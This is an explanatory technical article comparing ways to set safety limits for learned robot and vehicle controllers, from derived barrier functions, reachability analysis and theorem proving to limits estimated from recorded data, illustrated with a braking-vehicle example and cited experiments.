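# Safety limits for learned controllers: derived by formal analysis or estimated from data

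## What a safety limit on a learned controller is

A controller is a rule that takes the present state of a machine or process (a position, a speed, a temperature) and returns an action, such as a braking force or a valve setting. For most of the history of control engineering, people wrote these rules by hand. A learned controller, or policy, is instead produced by training, and is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Because nobody wrote the rule, engineers cannot simply read it to find out what the machine will do in situations that training did not cover. They therefore often add a safety limit, which is a boundary, in the states or in state-action pairs, that the controller may not cross. They can calculate that boundary from a model of the machine, estimate it from records of how the machine behaved, or estimate it first and then try to prove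 it correct.

Learned controllers already run real hardware. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes one that turned a 4.2 kg satellite, InnoCube, in orbit on 30 October 2025. It takes 39 numbers as input, including the pointing error, the rotation rates and the local magnetic field, and once a second returns three torque commands for the reaction wheels, the small flywheels whose spin turns the satellite. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026) counts seven successes in seven repeated trials, against three in seven for the satellite's conventional controller. This is good evidence that a controller trained wholly in simulation can work on the real machine, but weaker evidence that it outperforms the conventional one, because the mission had modest pointing requirements and its engineers had put no particular effort into the conventional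 controller's performance.

### How training changes a controller

Reinforcement learning, the method behind the satellite's controller, is training by trial and error. The policy picks an action, the machine or its simulator moves to a new state, and a reward function, which the designers wrote, returns a number for how well that step went. The state, the action and the state that followed make up one transition. Many algorithms store transitions with their rewards and use them to adjust the network, so that actions with better consequences become more likely. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the goal as the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards:

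V(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

Here s is a state, a is an action, R is the reward, and V is the value of the starting state. Designers usually multiply a reward that arrives t steps later by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so that distant rewards count for less. For the satellite, the reward was high when the pointing error was under about 1°, moderate when the error was shrinking, and negative when it grew. The wheel controller's initial training ran for 500 million simulated steps.

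Some algorithms also build a model that predicts the next state. Others, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls model-free, search for a good policy directly, without modeling how the machine works. With either kind, training can continue after the machine goes into service. Further training means any update of the controller, or of a learned limit, after engineers first set the limit.

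### States that have not failed but must

A vehicle is driving straight at a wall. Its state consists of its distance d from the wall and its speed v, and its brakes can slow it at a rate of at most a. The failure set, meaning the states that the vehicle must never reach, is simply all states in which it has hit the wall.

A safety limit must do more than keep the vehicle out of the failure set, because the vehicle can reach a state where it has not yet crashed but no action can prevent a crash. At full braking, the vehicle travels v²/(2a) before it stops, which is 33.3 m for v = 20 m/s and a = 6 m/s². If it is 30 m from the wall at that speed, it still satisfies a rule that only forbids crashing. But even if it brakes fully at once, it hits the wall 2.3 seconds later at about 6 m/s. To stop within 30 m, it would have to be moving at about 19 m/s or less.

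The states worth protecting are therefore those from which some sequence of actions avoids failure for ever. Mathematicians call the set of all of them the viability kernel. For the vehicle it is

d ≥ v²/(2a)

and Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, derive the same boundary for the same problem with a set to 1. The awkward states lie between the kernel and the failure set.

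A safety limit must enclose a control invariant set, but it need not follow the edge of the viability kernel exactly. A set of states is control invariant if, from every state in it, the machine has an action that keeps it in the set, so it can stay there indefinitely. The viability kernel is the largest such set that avoids failure. The rule d ≥ v²/8, which assumes braking of only 4 m/s², encloses a smaller one. It requires 50 m at 20 m/s, which is cautious but sound. The rule "stay at least 5 m from the wall" does not enclose a control invariant set, because a vehicle heading for the wall at 20 m/s can still be obeying the rule when it is already too close to avoid breaking it.

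Engineers can also define the limit over pairs of state and action, as *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (Massiani, Heim and Trimpe, 2021) does. At 34 m and 20 m/s, the vehicle is still inside the kernel. If it coasts for a tenth of a second, it reaches 32 m at the same speed and is outside. If it brakes fully instead, it stays inside. The state is therefore acceptable, but coasting from it is not.

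Avoiding failure for ever is a demanding standard, and work on learning often relaxes it. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts a state as viable if some policy avoids failure with high probability over a fixed number of steps. This makes the set of viable states easier to estimate, but the horizon has to be long enough. With a horizon of one second, the vehicle at 30 m would count as viable even though it cannot avoid crashing, because the crash is 2.3 seconds away.

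### Why a penalty for failure is not a limit

A simpler idea is to leave the limit out and subtract a large number p from the reward whenever the machine fails. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proved that if p is above some finite threshold, every optimal controller avoids failure from every state in the viability kernel and performs the task as well as the best safe controller. The proof covers deterministic systems in which, once failure is unavoidable, it happens within some bounded time. The paper also cites a benchmark in which penalty methods beat algorithms built specially for constraints.

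The first difficulty is finding the threshold, which depends on the rewards, the discount factor and the longest time that can pass between the point of no return and the failure. It grows exponentially with that time. In the braking example, the crash comes 2.3 seconds after the point of no return. At ten decisions a second and γ = 0.95, a penalty of 1,000 is discounted to about 300 at that point. At a hundred decisions a second, with the same γ, it is discounted to less than 0.01. A designer would raise γ to compensate, but that also changes the task.

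The threshold also depends on the task reward. In a simplified model of an orbiting satellite, any positive penalty was enough when the reward was 1 only at the exact target state. When the reward was 1 anywhere near the target position, at any speed, the penalty had to reach 111. Changing the task reward can therefore make a previously sufficient penalty too small.

The theorem also does not cover a neural network that only approximates the optimal controller. The proof relies on values inside the viability kernel being independent of values outside it, but adjusting a network's output for one state changes its output for others. Massiani, Heim and colleagues leave that case as an open question. Their result also applies only to the controller at the end of successful training. It does not cover crashes during training, which matter a good deal if the training happens on a real vehicle.

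Some widely used algorithms add a bonus for varying the choice of actions. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) found in *Viability of Future Actions* that, with this bonus, no finite penalty reproduces the constrained problem exactly, because every action, including the fatal ones, keeps some probability. A large enough penalty can approximate the constrained problem as closely as desired, and above a finite threshold the policy's most probable action is the right one. In theory, a designer can therefore still get a safe controller by running only that action.

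Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, object to fixed penalties on different grounds. They write about deep learning in general, and argue that a fixed penalty may miss the constrained solution whatever its size. That argument has less force here, since the theorem above shows that a large enough penalty can find the solution when the constraint is a strict ban on failure. Another of their arguments still applies in full. A penalty sets how much reward offsets a failure, but it states no level that the system must meet. Lowering the penalty relaxes the requirement, yet looks like routine tuning. An inspector can check a limit such as "never closer than v²/(2a)" against a log of the vehicle's runs, but can't do the same with a penalty such as "deduct 1,000 points per crash". The decisive difference seems to be that a penalty shapes what training favours, while a limit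 restricts what the machine may do whatever training has produced.

### The filter that enforces the limit

A safety limit only works if something enforces it while the machine runs. A safety filter sits between the controller and the machine, checks each proposed action against the limit, and changes the action if necessary. In *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues describe the ideal filter as one that keeps the machine safe for all time and changes the controller's proposed actions as little as possible.

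Suppose the vehicle is at 34 m and 20 m/s, and the policy proposes to coast for the next tenth of a second. The filter predicts that coasting would leave 32 m at 20 m/s, less than the required 33.3 m, so it rejects the action. It would have allowed coasting at 200 m. The filter instead commands braking at about 4 m/s², the smallest correction that keeps the vehicle inside the limit. A cruder filter would switch to full braking.

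This check does not depend on how the controller works, and the controller can even be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 incident in which a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system predicted the collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up. They argue that because such a mechanism is separate from the controller, engineers need not verify it again each time they change the controller. This is a large part of its appeal for learned controllers, which change often. However, the guarantee still depends on how accurate the limit inside the filter is.

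### Calculated or fitted

An engineer who knows the vehicle's braking deceleration a can calculate the limit, v²/(2a), from the laws of motion without any test runs. Otherwise, the engineer can record the distance from the wall and the speed at which full braking began in each run, and whether the vehicle hit the wall. The engineer then draws the boundary between the runs that ended in a crash and those that did not. If the boundary is fitted as d ≥ k·v² with enough good runs, k should come out near 0.083, which is 1/(2a) for a = 6 m/s², giving the same curve as the calculation.

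The calculated limit is wrong if the assumed braking deceleration a is wrong. For example, if rain cuts the available braking to 4 m/s², the distance required at 20 m/s is 50 m, and a limit calculated for a dry road is 17 m too short. The fitted limit doesn't depend on an assumed value of a, but fitting it requires test runs, including some that end in crashes, and it is a guess at speeds that weren't tested.

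There are three positions on how engineers should set the limit. The first is that they should derive it from a model, often as a barrier function (a formula whose sign shows whether a state is safe), because a proof covers every state in the model, including those the machine has never visited. The second is that they should estimate it from recorded behaviour, for instance with a safety critic (a network that predicts failure), because the records come from the real machine and a good model may not exist. The third is that they should learn a candidate limit in training and accept it only if it passes a mathematical check, which keeps the flexibility of learning and requires proof only at the end.

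Much of the argument is about what happens when training continues, since both the controller and the limit can change. The InnoCube engineers changed the limit first and then the controller, and people decided what the limit was at every stage. Between launch and the first test, the engineers tightened the limits in a separate monitor, the Safety Cage, which from then on shut off the learned controller if the satellite turned faster than 20° per second about any axis. They also capped the wheels' speed and torque, and later relaxed those caps somewhat. The controller had trained with no limit on rotation rate and might well have tripped the monitor during large turns, so Djebko and colleagues trained it further under the new constraints.

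An estimated limit can depend on the controller whose runs it was fitted to. Suppose the vehicle's policy has so far learned to brake at only 4 m/s². From 40 m at 20 m/s it crashes, although full braking would have stopped it in 33.3 m. A limit fitted to that policy's runs will be near 50 m. If the policy is trained until it brakes at 6 m/s² and the limit is refitted to the new runs, the boundary moves to 33.3 m, even though the brakes and the wall are the same. The viability kernel does not change, because it depends only on what the machine can do.

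In that case the move is a correction, but it could as easily be an error. The term drift covers any change in an estimated limit that nobody decided on. Engineers can freeze the limit, but its accuracy can still change, since further training may take the controller to speeds and distances for which the old runs provide no evidence. Massiani and colleagues add that the critical set, the fatal actions a filter has to exclude for a particular policy, changes with the policy.

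## The case for deriving limits from a model of the system

A thousand successful stops from 20 m/s are weak evidence about a stop from 35 m/s. A derived limit, calculated or proved from a model of the machine, applies at both speeds. For a braking deceleration of a = 6 m/s², the formula d ≥ v²/(2a) gives a minimum distance of 102 m to stop from 35 m/s, whether or not the vehicle has ever gone that fast.

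A derived limit also suits a controller that learns. It typically restricts actions regardless of which controller proposes them, so engineers can keep it when they retrain the controller.

Researchers from several branches of control theory and computer science favor deriving limits from a model. Aaron Ames works on barrier functions, Claire Tomlin on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, André Platzer and Nathan Fulton on computer-checked proofs, and Matthias Althoff on calculating all the states a machine could reach. They accept learning but object to relying on tests alone. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, point out that a proof usually identifies a set of safe actions but not which is most efficient, and they leave that choice to the learned controller. Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2021), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement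 Learning*, argue that a purely statistical guarantee of safety would require an unrealistic amount of data.

### The argument that the methods share

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm, Althoff and colleagues, 2022) puts the argument in a general form. It starts from a function φ(s, a), which returns 1 if a check has verified action a as safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. The check calculates every state the machine might reach by taking the action, allowing for disturbances and inaccuracies in the model. The action passes if all of these states are acceptable and each offers at least one further action that passes the same check.

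If the machine starts in a state that has a verified action and takes that action, any state it then reaches is acceptable and also has a verified action. By induction, the same holds at every later step, so the machine never fails as long as it takes only verified actions.

This reasoning doesn't depend on how the controller chooses among the verified actions. The guarantee therefore holds for an untrained network that picks among them at random as well as for a trained one. It also holds during training, while the network's weights are changing and a penalty for failure may not yet have taught the controller anything.

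The check may reject a safe action but must never accept a dangerous one, so engineers can replace a complicated model with a simpler, more pessimistic one. For example, a vehicle's braking deceleration depends on its tyres, load and brake temperature, but if it never falls below 4 m/s², the rule d ≥ v²/8 is safe without a model of any of these factors.

Krasowski and colleagues also compared three ways of applying the check, using a simulated pendulum and a simulated four-rotor drone. The check can replace a rejected action with some safe action, such as full braking, replace it with the closest safe action, or let the policy choose only among safe actions. None of these led to a failure, as the theorem predicts for a machine that matches its model. The first method performed best on average over five learning algorithms, and training improved further when the designers subtracted a small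 penalty from the reward at each intervention.

The general form does not specify how to obtain φ for a real machine. Barrier functions, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and theorem proving are ways to do this, and the example of the vehicle approaching the wall is simple enough to work through with all three.

### Barrier functions

A barrier function h is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. For the vehicle, a natural choice is

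h = d − v²/(2a)

which is the distance that would remain after full braking. At 40 m and 20 m/s, with a = 6 m/s², h is 6.7 m.

The theory rests on Nagumo's 1942 theorem that a machine stays in the safe set exactly when h is not decreasing at any point on the edge. An engineer could apply this directly with a filter that does nothing until h reaches zero and then switches to full braking, but Wabersich and colleagues note that such a filter tends to chatter, switching rapidly back and forth near the edge.

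Some earlier work on barrier functions went to the other extreme and required h not to decrease anywhere in the safe set. For the vehicle this would be absurd. The distance shrinks at rate v, and the speed changes at rate u, the acceleration, which is negative when the vehicle brakes. The rate of change of h is therefore

dh/dt = −v − (v/a)·u

and this is non-negative only if u ≤ −a. The vehicle would have to brake fully at any distance, even a kilometre from the wall.

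Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, use a weaker condition:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here α is a positive constant, although the theory allows any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at zero. Far from the edge, h is large and may fall quickly, but near the edge it may fall only slowly. On the edge, the condition becomes Nagumo's. The form with a constant α is still standard, and *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) uses it.

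Putting the vehicle's dh/dt into the condition gives −v − (v/a)·u ≥ −αh. Solving for u gives the highest acceleration that the filter may allow:

u ≤ a·(αh/v − 1)

At v = 20 m/s and a = 6 m/s², the formula gives these values:

| Distance from wall | h | Highest u with α = 1 | Highest u with α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3 m | 0 m | −6 m/s² | −6 m/s² |
| 40 m | 6.7 m | −4 m/s² | −2 m/s² |
| 53.3 m | 20 m | 0 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
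| 60 m | 26.7 m | 2 m/s² | 10 m/s² |

With α = 1, the filter requires braking of 4 m/s² at 40 m, allows coasting at 53.3 m, and allows an acceleration of 2 m/s² at 60 m. A larger α lets the vehicle approach the edge faster and brake later. In either case, h can't shrink faster than exponentially, since the condition implies h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−αt). If h starts at 6.7 m and α = 1, h is still at least 2.5 m after one second and never falls below zero.

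For the vehicle, the permitted action closest to the proposed one is the lower of the proposed acceleration and the bound. For a machine with several motors, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at each step, minimising ‖u − u_proposed‖² subject to the barrier condition. For a large class of machines, the action enters the equations of motion linearly, so the condition is linear in u and a computer can solve the problem very quickly. Ames and colleagues mention related programs that ran 200 to 1,000 times a second on a walking robot and on scale cars. Wabersich and colleagues describe a barrier filter that kept a racing drone inside a permitted area at about 100 km/h, using only its onboard sensors and computer.

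The case for using such filters with learning rests mostly on a theorem in the 2016 paper that covers a whole class of controllers. If h is a barrier function, any controller that always chooses from the permitted actions keeps the machine in the safe set, provided that its action varies smoothly enough with the state (technically, that it is Lipschitz continuous). A learned policy that samples its actions at random does not meet this smoothness requirement. A computer that acts only ten times a second doesn't strictly meet it either, but researchers have developed separate versions of the theory for controllers that act at intervals.

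The harder problem is finding h. In every safe state, the function must permit at least one action that the machine can carry out. The choice h = d − v²/(2a) meets this requirement because the bound on u is never below −a when h is at least zero, so full braking always satisfies the bound. The more obvious choice h = d − 5, for "stay at least 5 m from the wall", fails. Its rate of change is −v, which does not depend on the acceleration, so in any given state the condition permits either every action or none.

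Ames and colleagues give a way to repair such functions when the actuators have unlimited power, but describe the case with limits as an open question, and it is still only partly solved. The filter's optimisation problem may have no solution when the safety condition and the actuator limits conflict. For machines with linear equations of motion, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) give tests that certify a region in which a solution always exists, in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*. For a complicated nonlinear machine, engineers may have to settle for a small safe set, or train a network to serve as h and then try to verify it.

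### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability replaces the search for a suitable h with a calculation. It begins with a margin l(x), a function of the state x that is negative in the failure set. For the vehicle, l is the distance from the wall. Any plan of control actions produces a trajectory, and somewhere along it the margin is at its smallest. The value function V gives the largest such minimum that any plan can achieve:

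V(x) = max over control plans of [ min over future times t of l(x(t)) ]

If V(x) is negative, every plan from x leads to failure. Otherwise, some plan avoids failure forever, so the states with V(x) ≥ 0 are exactly the viability kernel.

The vehicle's best plan is to brake fully at once, and its margin is then smallest when it stops, at d − v²/(2a). V is therefore the same function as h in the barrier method, but only because this example is very simple. For most machines nobody can write V as a formula, and a barrier function that an engineer finds by hand encloses only part of the kernel.

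The method also handles disturbances. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, a 2017 tutorial by Bansal, Chen and colleagues including Tomlin, treats the problem as a game between the controller, which tries to keep the margin large, and the disturbance, which is assumed to always take the worst value within fixed bounds. At each instant, the disturbance may even depend on the action the controller has just chosen. The tutorial explains that this is because one of the possible gusts will be the worst for that action and the guarantee has to cover it, not because wind reacts to a controller.

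Suppose that wind or a slope can change the vehicle's acceleration by up to 1 m/s² either way. In the worst case it always pushes towards the wall, so full braking achieves only 5 m/s², and V becomes d − v²/(2·5). The required distance at 20 m/s rises from 33.3 m to 40 m. The second player can also be another vehicle. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, two aircraft must stay five miles apart, and the calculation finds every state from which one could force a conflict however well the other evades.

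To find V, a computer solves a differential equation. With the disturbance w included, the equation that Wabersich and colleagues use becomes

0 = min{ l(x) − V(x), max over u of min over w of ∇V(x)·f(x, u, w) }

The function f gives the rates at which the state variables change, so ∇V·f is the rate at which V changes. The equation requires that V never exceed the present margin and that the best control can always stop V from falling. Where V is below the present margin, the best control against the worst disturbance holds V constant. For example, when the vehicle without wind is at 60 m and 20 m/s, the margin is 60 m and V is 26.7 m. Full braking reduces the distance and the stopping distance at the same rate, so V stays at 26.7 m until the vehicle stops with 26.7 m left.

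The computation usually covers a finite horizon. It divides the state space into a grid, starts at the end of the horizon, where V equals l, and steps backwards in time, finding the best action against the worst disturbance at every grid point. The resulting table gives both the limit and the action that enforces it. A filter can leave the controller's action unchanged while V is above a small positive number, which allows for numerical error, and otherwise apply the action that raises V fastest or lets it fall least.

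The grid is also the method's main weakness. With 100 points for each state variable, two variables need 10,000 points, four need 100 million and six need a trillion. Wabersich and colleagues computed V for a pendulum, which has two variables, on a grid of 101 by 201 points in about a minute on a standard laptop. If each point took as long, two such pendulums in a single four-variable calculation would take about two weeks, and three would take nearly 800 years. Faster computers help little, since each added variable multiplies the work. *From Space to Time* (2025) gives five or six state variables as the practical limit, and *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) still describes the classical method as limited to low-dimensional systems.

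Engineers can sometimes handle more variables by splitting the problem. Bansal and colleagues report exact results for a quadrotor model with ten variables, too many for a single grid. This was possible because the model's equations separate into smaller groups that share only some variables. Where the equations do not separate exactly, an engineer can treat some variables as disturbances, which keeps the result safe but makes it more cautious than necessary. Research on exact splitting continues, for instance in *Exact Decomposition of Value Functions for Two-Player Games in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026). These techniques depend on the structure of the particular machine. The grid also needs to cover only the variables that affect safety. The InnoCube controller receives 39 numbers, but a limit on its rotation rate would involve far fewer.

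Wabersich and colleagues compared Hamilton-Jacobi and barrier filters on a simulated upright pendulum that had to stay within 0.3 radians of vertical. For six seconds they fed the filters full-torque commands in alternating directions, and both filters kept the pendulum safe. The Hamilton-Jacobi filter had the larger safe set and changed the commands less, while the barrier filter produced smoother torque. They also tested a predictive filter, which recalculates a short backup plan at every step instead of storing a limit. With a long enough horizon, its safe set was as large as the Hamilton-Jacobi one, but the computation during operation grew by several orders of magnitude. All of the filters had a perfect model, so the experiment provides no evidence about how they cope with model error.

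Bansal and colleagues also describe a hardware test in which a quadrotor used reinforcement learning in flight, behind a Hamilton-Jacobi filter, and did not crash. The safety analysis modeled the aircraft as a single point with mass, which supports the claim that a crude model can be enough. However, the system also revised this analysis as new measurements came in, so the limit was not derived from the model alone.

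### Theorem proving

Platzer's approach is to write the machine and its controller as a kind of program and prove a theorem about every possible run of it. He developed a logic for this purpose, differential dynamic logic, which can describe a computer that acts at intervals while the physical process continues between its decisions. The theorems have the form

init → [ {ctrl; plant}* ] safe

In this formula, *init* describes the permitted starting states, *ctrl* the actions the controller may choose, and *plant* the differential equations of the physical process. The star means that the cycle of decision and motion may repeat any number of times, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The formula therefore means that if the machine starts in a permitted state, it is in a safe state after any number of cycles.

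The important part is *ctrl*, because it need not describe any particular controller. Hunt and colleagues give a model of a vehicle approaching an obstacle in which the controller may choose any acceleration u that passes a test. With a for the maximum braking, as before, the test is

2a·(d − ε) > v² + (u + a)·(uT² + 2Tv)

T is the longest time between two decisions, and ε is a margin for errors in the measured distance. The formula checks that the vehicle could still stop if it kept the acceleration u for the full time T and then braked as hard as possible.

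With decisions every tenth of a second and perfect measurement, a vehicle at 20 m/s may coast only if it is more than 35.3 m from the obstacle, because it would cover 2 m before the next decision and then need 33.3 m to stop. To accelerate at 2 m/s², it needs just over 36 m. At 34 m it must brake at about 4 m/s². This test is less cautious than the barrier filter with α = 1, which already requires that much braking at 40 m, but the stop is more abrupt. Unlike the basic barrier theorem, the test also accounts for the delay between decisions.

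The proof uses a loop invariant, a condition that stays true however often the cycle repeats. A suitable one here is 2a·(d − ε) > v², meaning that the vehicle can still stop in time. The proof then needs three facts:

1. The invariant holds in every permitted starting state.
2. Whenever the invariant holds, the vehicle has not hit the obstacle.
3. If the invariant holds before a cycle, it holds after the cycle, whichever permitted acceleration the controller chose.

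A program named KeYmaera X checks each step of the proof, but no algorithm can settle every question of this type, and Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that finding a proof is difficult in practice. People wrote the proof procedures used for the models in their experiments.

To limit what a real vehicle does, a theorem about its model has to be turned into something that runs on board. A technique called ModelPlex converts the formula into monitors, which are expressions in ordinary arithmetic, and proves that they match the theorem. The controller monitor takes the current state and a proposed action and is true only if *ctrl* permits that action. For the vehicle, it amounts to the inequality above. The on-board computer evaluates this one expression using the measured distance and speed and the proposed acceleration. This takes very little time because the difficult reasoning was done in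 advance.

ModelPlex can also generate a model monitor, which compares what the machine did with what *plant* allows. If the vehicle coasts for a tenth of a second from 60 m at 20 m/s, it should be at 58 m and still moving at 20 m/s. If it isn't, the model did not describe the real motion, and the theorem no longer applies to what happens next.

Fulton and Platzer proved that a machine using these monitors stays safe while it learns, provided the model is accurate. Their theorem assumes only that the learning algorithm has a procedure for choosing actions and one for updating what the controller has learned, so it applies to both simple tables of values and large neural networks.

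They then tested this on a simulated car that had to follow another without hitting it or losing it. After 100,000 training steps, they ran the resulting controllers from 12,848 starting states in which a safe policy existed. The controller trained by ordinary reinforcement learning crashed from 10,492 of them and followed successfully from 72. The controller trained with the monitors never crashed, but it fell too far behind from 12,375 states and followed successfully from only 473. The absence of crashes confirms the theorem in a simulator that obeyed the model. The other figures show that neither controller had learned to follow well, and that a controller can avoid crashes and still fail at its task.

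Hunt and colleagues extended the method to controllers that receive only camera-like images. A separately trained network located the obstacles, and the monitor used their positions to check each action. In four simulated environments, the system never entered an unsafe state during training. In one of them, hitting an obstacle created extra items to collect for reward, so the policy with the highest reward was dangerous. The monitor prevented this policy without any change to the reward. Hunt and colleagues also proved that the best policy under the monitor is the best of all the policies it classifies as safe, so training with the monitor doesn't steer the controller towards a worse one.

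### A limit for any controller and a proof about one network

Engineers can also try to prove that a particular trained network is safe. This is easy to confuse with deriving a limit from a model of the system, since both use formal proof. But a proof about the network may no longer hold once further training changes its weights, whereas the derived limit doesn't depend on those weights.

A proof that a particular network, connected to a particular vehicle, always brakes in time depends on the network's exact weights. If further training changes the weights even slightly, the proof no longer applies, although the new network may be just as safe. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, notes that verification before deployment must therefore be repeated after every update of the policy. For an autonomous car, engineers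 would also have to specify in advance every traffic situation the car might meet, whereas a check during operation has to deal only with the current one.

It is also hard to prove things about whole networks. Mitsch writes in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* that including an exact copy of a network in a formal model usually makes it infeasible to prove safety for unlimited time. Tools that track a network and its environment together over a limited time accumulate so much uncertainty that their guarantees last a few seconds at most, which is of little use for a flight of several hours.

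Mitsch instead divides the work between two tools. A theorem prover first establishes a control envelope, which describes which actions are safe in which states. This proof holds over an unlimited time horizon and doesn't involve the network. A separate tool then checks whether the network's outputs stay inside the envelope for all inputs. If the network passes, the filter should never need to intervene. If training continues, engineers only have to repeat the network check, and until they do, a monitor that enforces the envelope still protects the machine.

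For the vehicle, the envelope is the inequality with d, v, u and T. Suppose a tool has confirmed that a network always satisfies this inequality, but after another week of training the network outputs a command to coast when d is 34 m and v is 20 m/s. The confirmation no longer applies to the retrained network, but the inequality is unchanged, so the monitor rejects the action. Massiani and colleagues raised the difficulty that the fatal actions a filter must exclude can differ from one policy to the next. A derived limit avoids this difficulty because it excludes every action that could take the system out of the safe set, including those the current policy would never take.

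The limit still holds after a change of weights, reward or learning algorithm, because its derivation uses none of these. Worn brakes, a heavier load or a longer delay between decisions would invalidate it, because they change a or T. Engineers therefore have to check the derivation again if retraining comes with new hardware or a new task in unfamiliar surroundings, but retraining alone does not require a new check.

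### What the guarantee assumes

The full argument for a derived limit has five premises:

1. The failure set contains everything that must not happen.
2. The model is right, in the sense that it allows for everything the real machine and its surroundings can do that bears on safety.
3. The limit encloses a set of states in which the machine always has a safe action within its power, and the calculation or proof of this is correct.
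4. The machine starts inside that set.
5. The filter knows the state accurately enough, and no action reaches the machine without passing through it.

From these it follows that the machine never fails, whatever controller proposes the actions and however often that controller changes.

The reasoning is valid, so any dispute must be about the premises. Engineers can prove mathematically that the limit leaves a safe action in every state, and using a program such as KeYmaera X makes errors in the proof unlikely. They can also start the machine in a safe state and route every command through the filter.

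Deciding what counts as a failure requires judgement. Krasowski notes that people understand "never collide" intuitively but that a formal version is often hard to write. If it is too strict, a vehicle at a junction may be allowed only to stand still. In traffic, engineers therefore often adopt a weaker standard that does not count collisions other road users made unavoidable, so the guarantee covers less than a passenger might assume.

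Measurement is a weak point when the state comes from images. Hunt and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the network locating the obstacles is never wrong by more than a fixed distance. They call this a strong assumption and say no method exists for verifying it.

Every theorem above depends on the model being right, and none of them can prove that it is. Those who defend derived limits generally acknowledge this. Hunt and colleagues list the model's correctness among their formal assumptions, and Fulton and Platzer write it into their theorem. Krasowski and colleagues go further and say that provably safe reinforcement learning does not apply where no suitable safety model exists.

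They argue that the premise is less demanding than it seems. The model has to cover only what matters for safety, and Hunt and colleagues make no claim about its accuracy elsewhere. It also doesn't have to be precise. Krasowski and colleagues require a conformant model, which is one whose range of predicted behaviour contains everything the real system does. For example, a model in which a vehicle's brakes decelerate it at anything between 4 and 7 m/s² conforms to a vehicle that achieves 6 on a dry road and 4 in rain, even though it predicts neither exactly. A wider range makes the limit tighter, which sacrifices some performance. Control engineers have relied on models of this kind for decades, which Hunt and colleagues offer as evidence that the assumption is often reasonable.

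This defence is convincing for a machine's own motion, where the physics is familiar and engineers can measure the few quantities that matter, but it is weaker for the machine's surroundings. Krasowski observes that a model of the vehicle is often available, or that engineers can estimate a conformant one from recorded trajectories, but that uncertainty about the future movements of other road users is typically large. Even for the vehicle's own motion, the range of 4 to 7 m/s² has to come from measurements of real brakes. The proof extends those measurements to untested states, but it can't compensate for missing ones.

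## The case for estimating limits from recorded behaviour

Deriving a limit requires a model of everything that affects safety, and for some hazards nobody has such a model. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a robot arm lifting an open bag of Skittles off a table. If the arm grips the closed end and pulls up sharply, the sweets fall out. Whether sweets spill depends on how the soft bag folds and how the loose sweets slide inside it, which would be extremely difficult to put into equations. But anyone watching a recording can see whether sweets have spilled, so engineers can collect examples of the failure without a mathematical description of it.

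Researchers who build limits from records include Andrea Bajcsy at Carnegie Mellon University, Chuchu Fan at MIT and Jan Peters at the Technical University of Darmstadt. They mostly accept the theory behind derived limits, and several of them start from the value function of Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. But they don't think engineers always need equations of motion to find a limit. A machine's records contain the effects of friction, soft materials and slow motors, including effects nobody thought to model.

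### Hazards without an equation

Nakamura and colleagues kept the structure of reachability analysis and replaced each part of it with something learned. Their system compresses the camera images into a list of numbers z, the latent state. A network called a world model predicts the next latent state z′ from z and the arm's action. Another network, trained on images that people had labelled, returns a margin l(z), which is negative if sweets have already spilled. The value function is then

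V(z) = min{ l(z), max over actions of V(z′) }

V(z) is negative if the world model predicts that every sequence of actions leads to a spill. The team approximated V by reinforcement learning on the world model's predictions, so they spilled no real sweets at this stage. The filter allows an action if the predicted next state has a V above 0.3, and otherwise substitutes the action that keeps V highest.

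The team recorded 1,300 attempts on a real arm: 1,000 with random movements, 150 clean lifts and 150 lifts that spilled. To test the filter, they trained a deliberately bad policy on demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed shut. This policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 lifts without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and 3 of those 4 lost a single sweet. Another policy, trained on careful lifts, dropped one sweet in 15 lifts both with and without the filter, so the filter did not seem to hinder it. A limit with that failure rate on the bad policy would be useless around anything dangerous, but the realistic alternative here was to have no limit.

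The filter also prevented spills from Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth, neither of which was in its training data. It failed with classic and peanut M&M's, whose bags are stiffer, so the limit seems to carry over to changes in appearance but not to changes in how the bag moves.

When a hazard has no equation, there is no correct answer to check an estimate against, so Nakamura and colleagues also tested their method on a simulated car avoiding a round obstacle, where a grid calculation gives the exact answer. From 250 starting states in which a collision was avoidable, the filter that worked from images avoided it in 240, and a filter that learned from the car's true state avoided it in 246. When the team removed right turns from the training data, the filter became too cautious, classifying states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car. Missing failures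 are more dangerous than missing manoeuvres, because a world model trained without examples of spills can't predict one.

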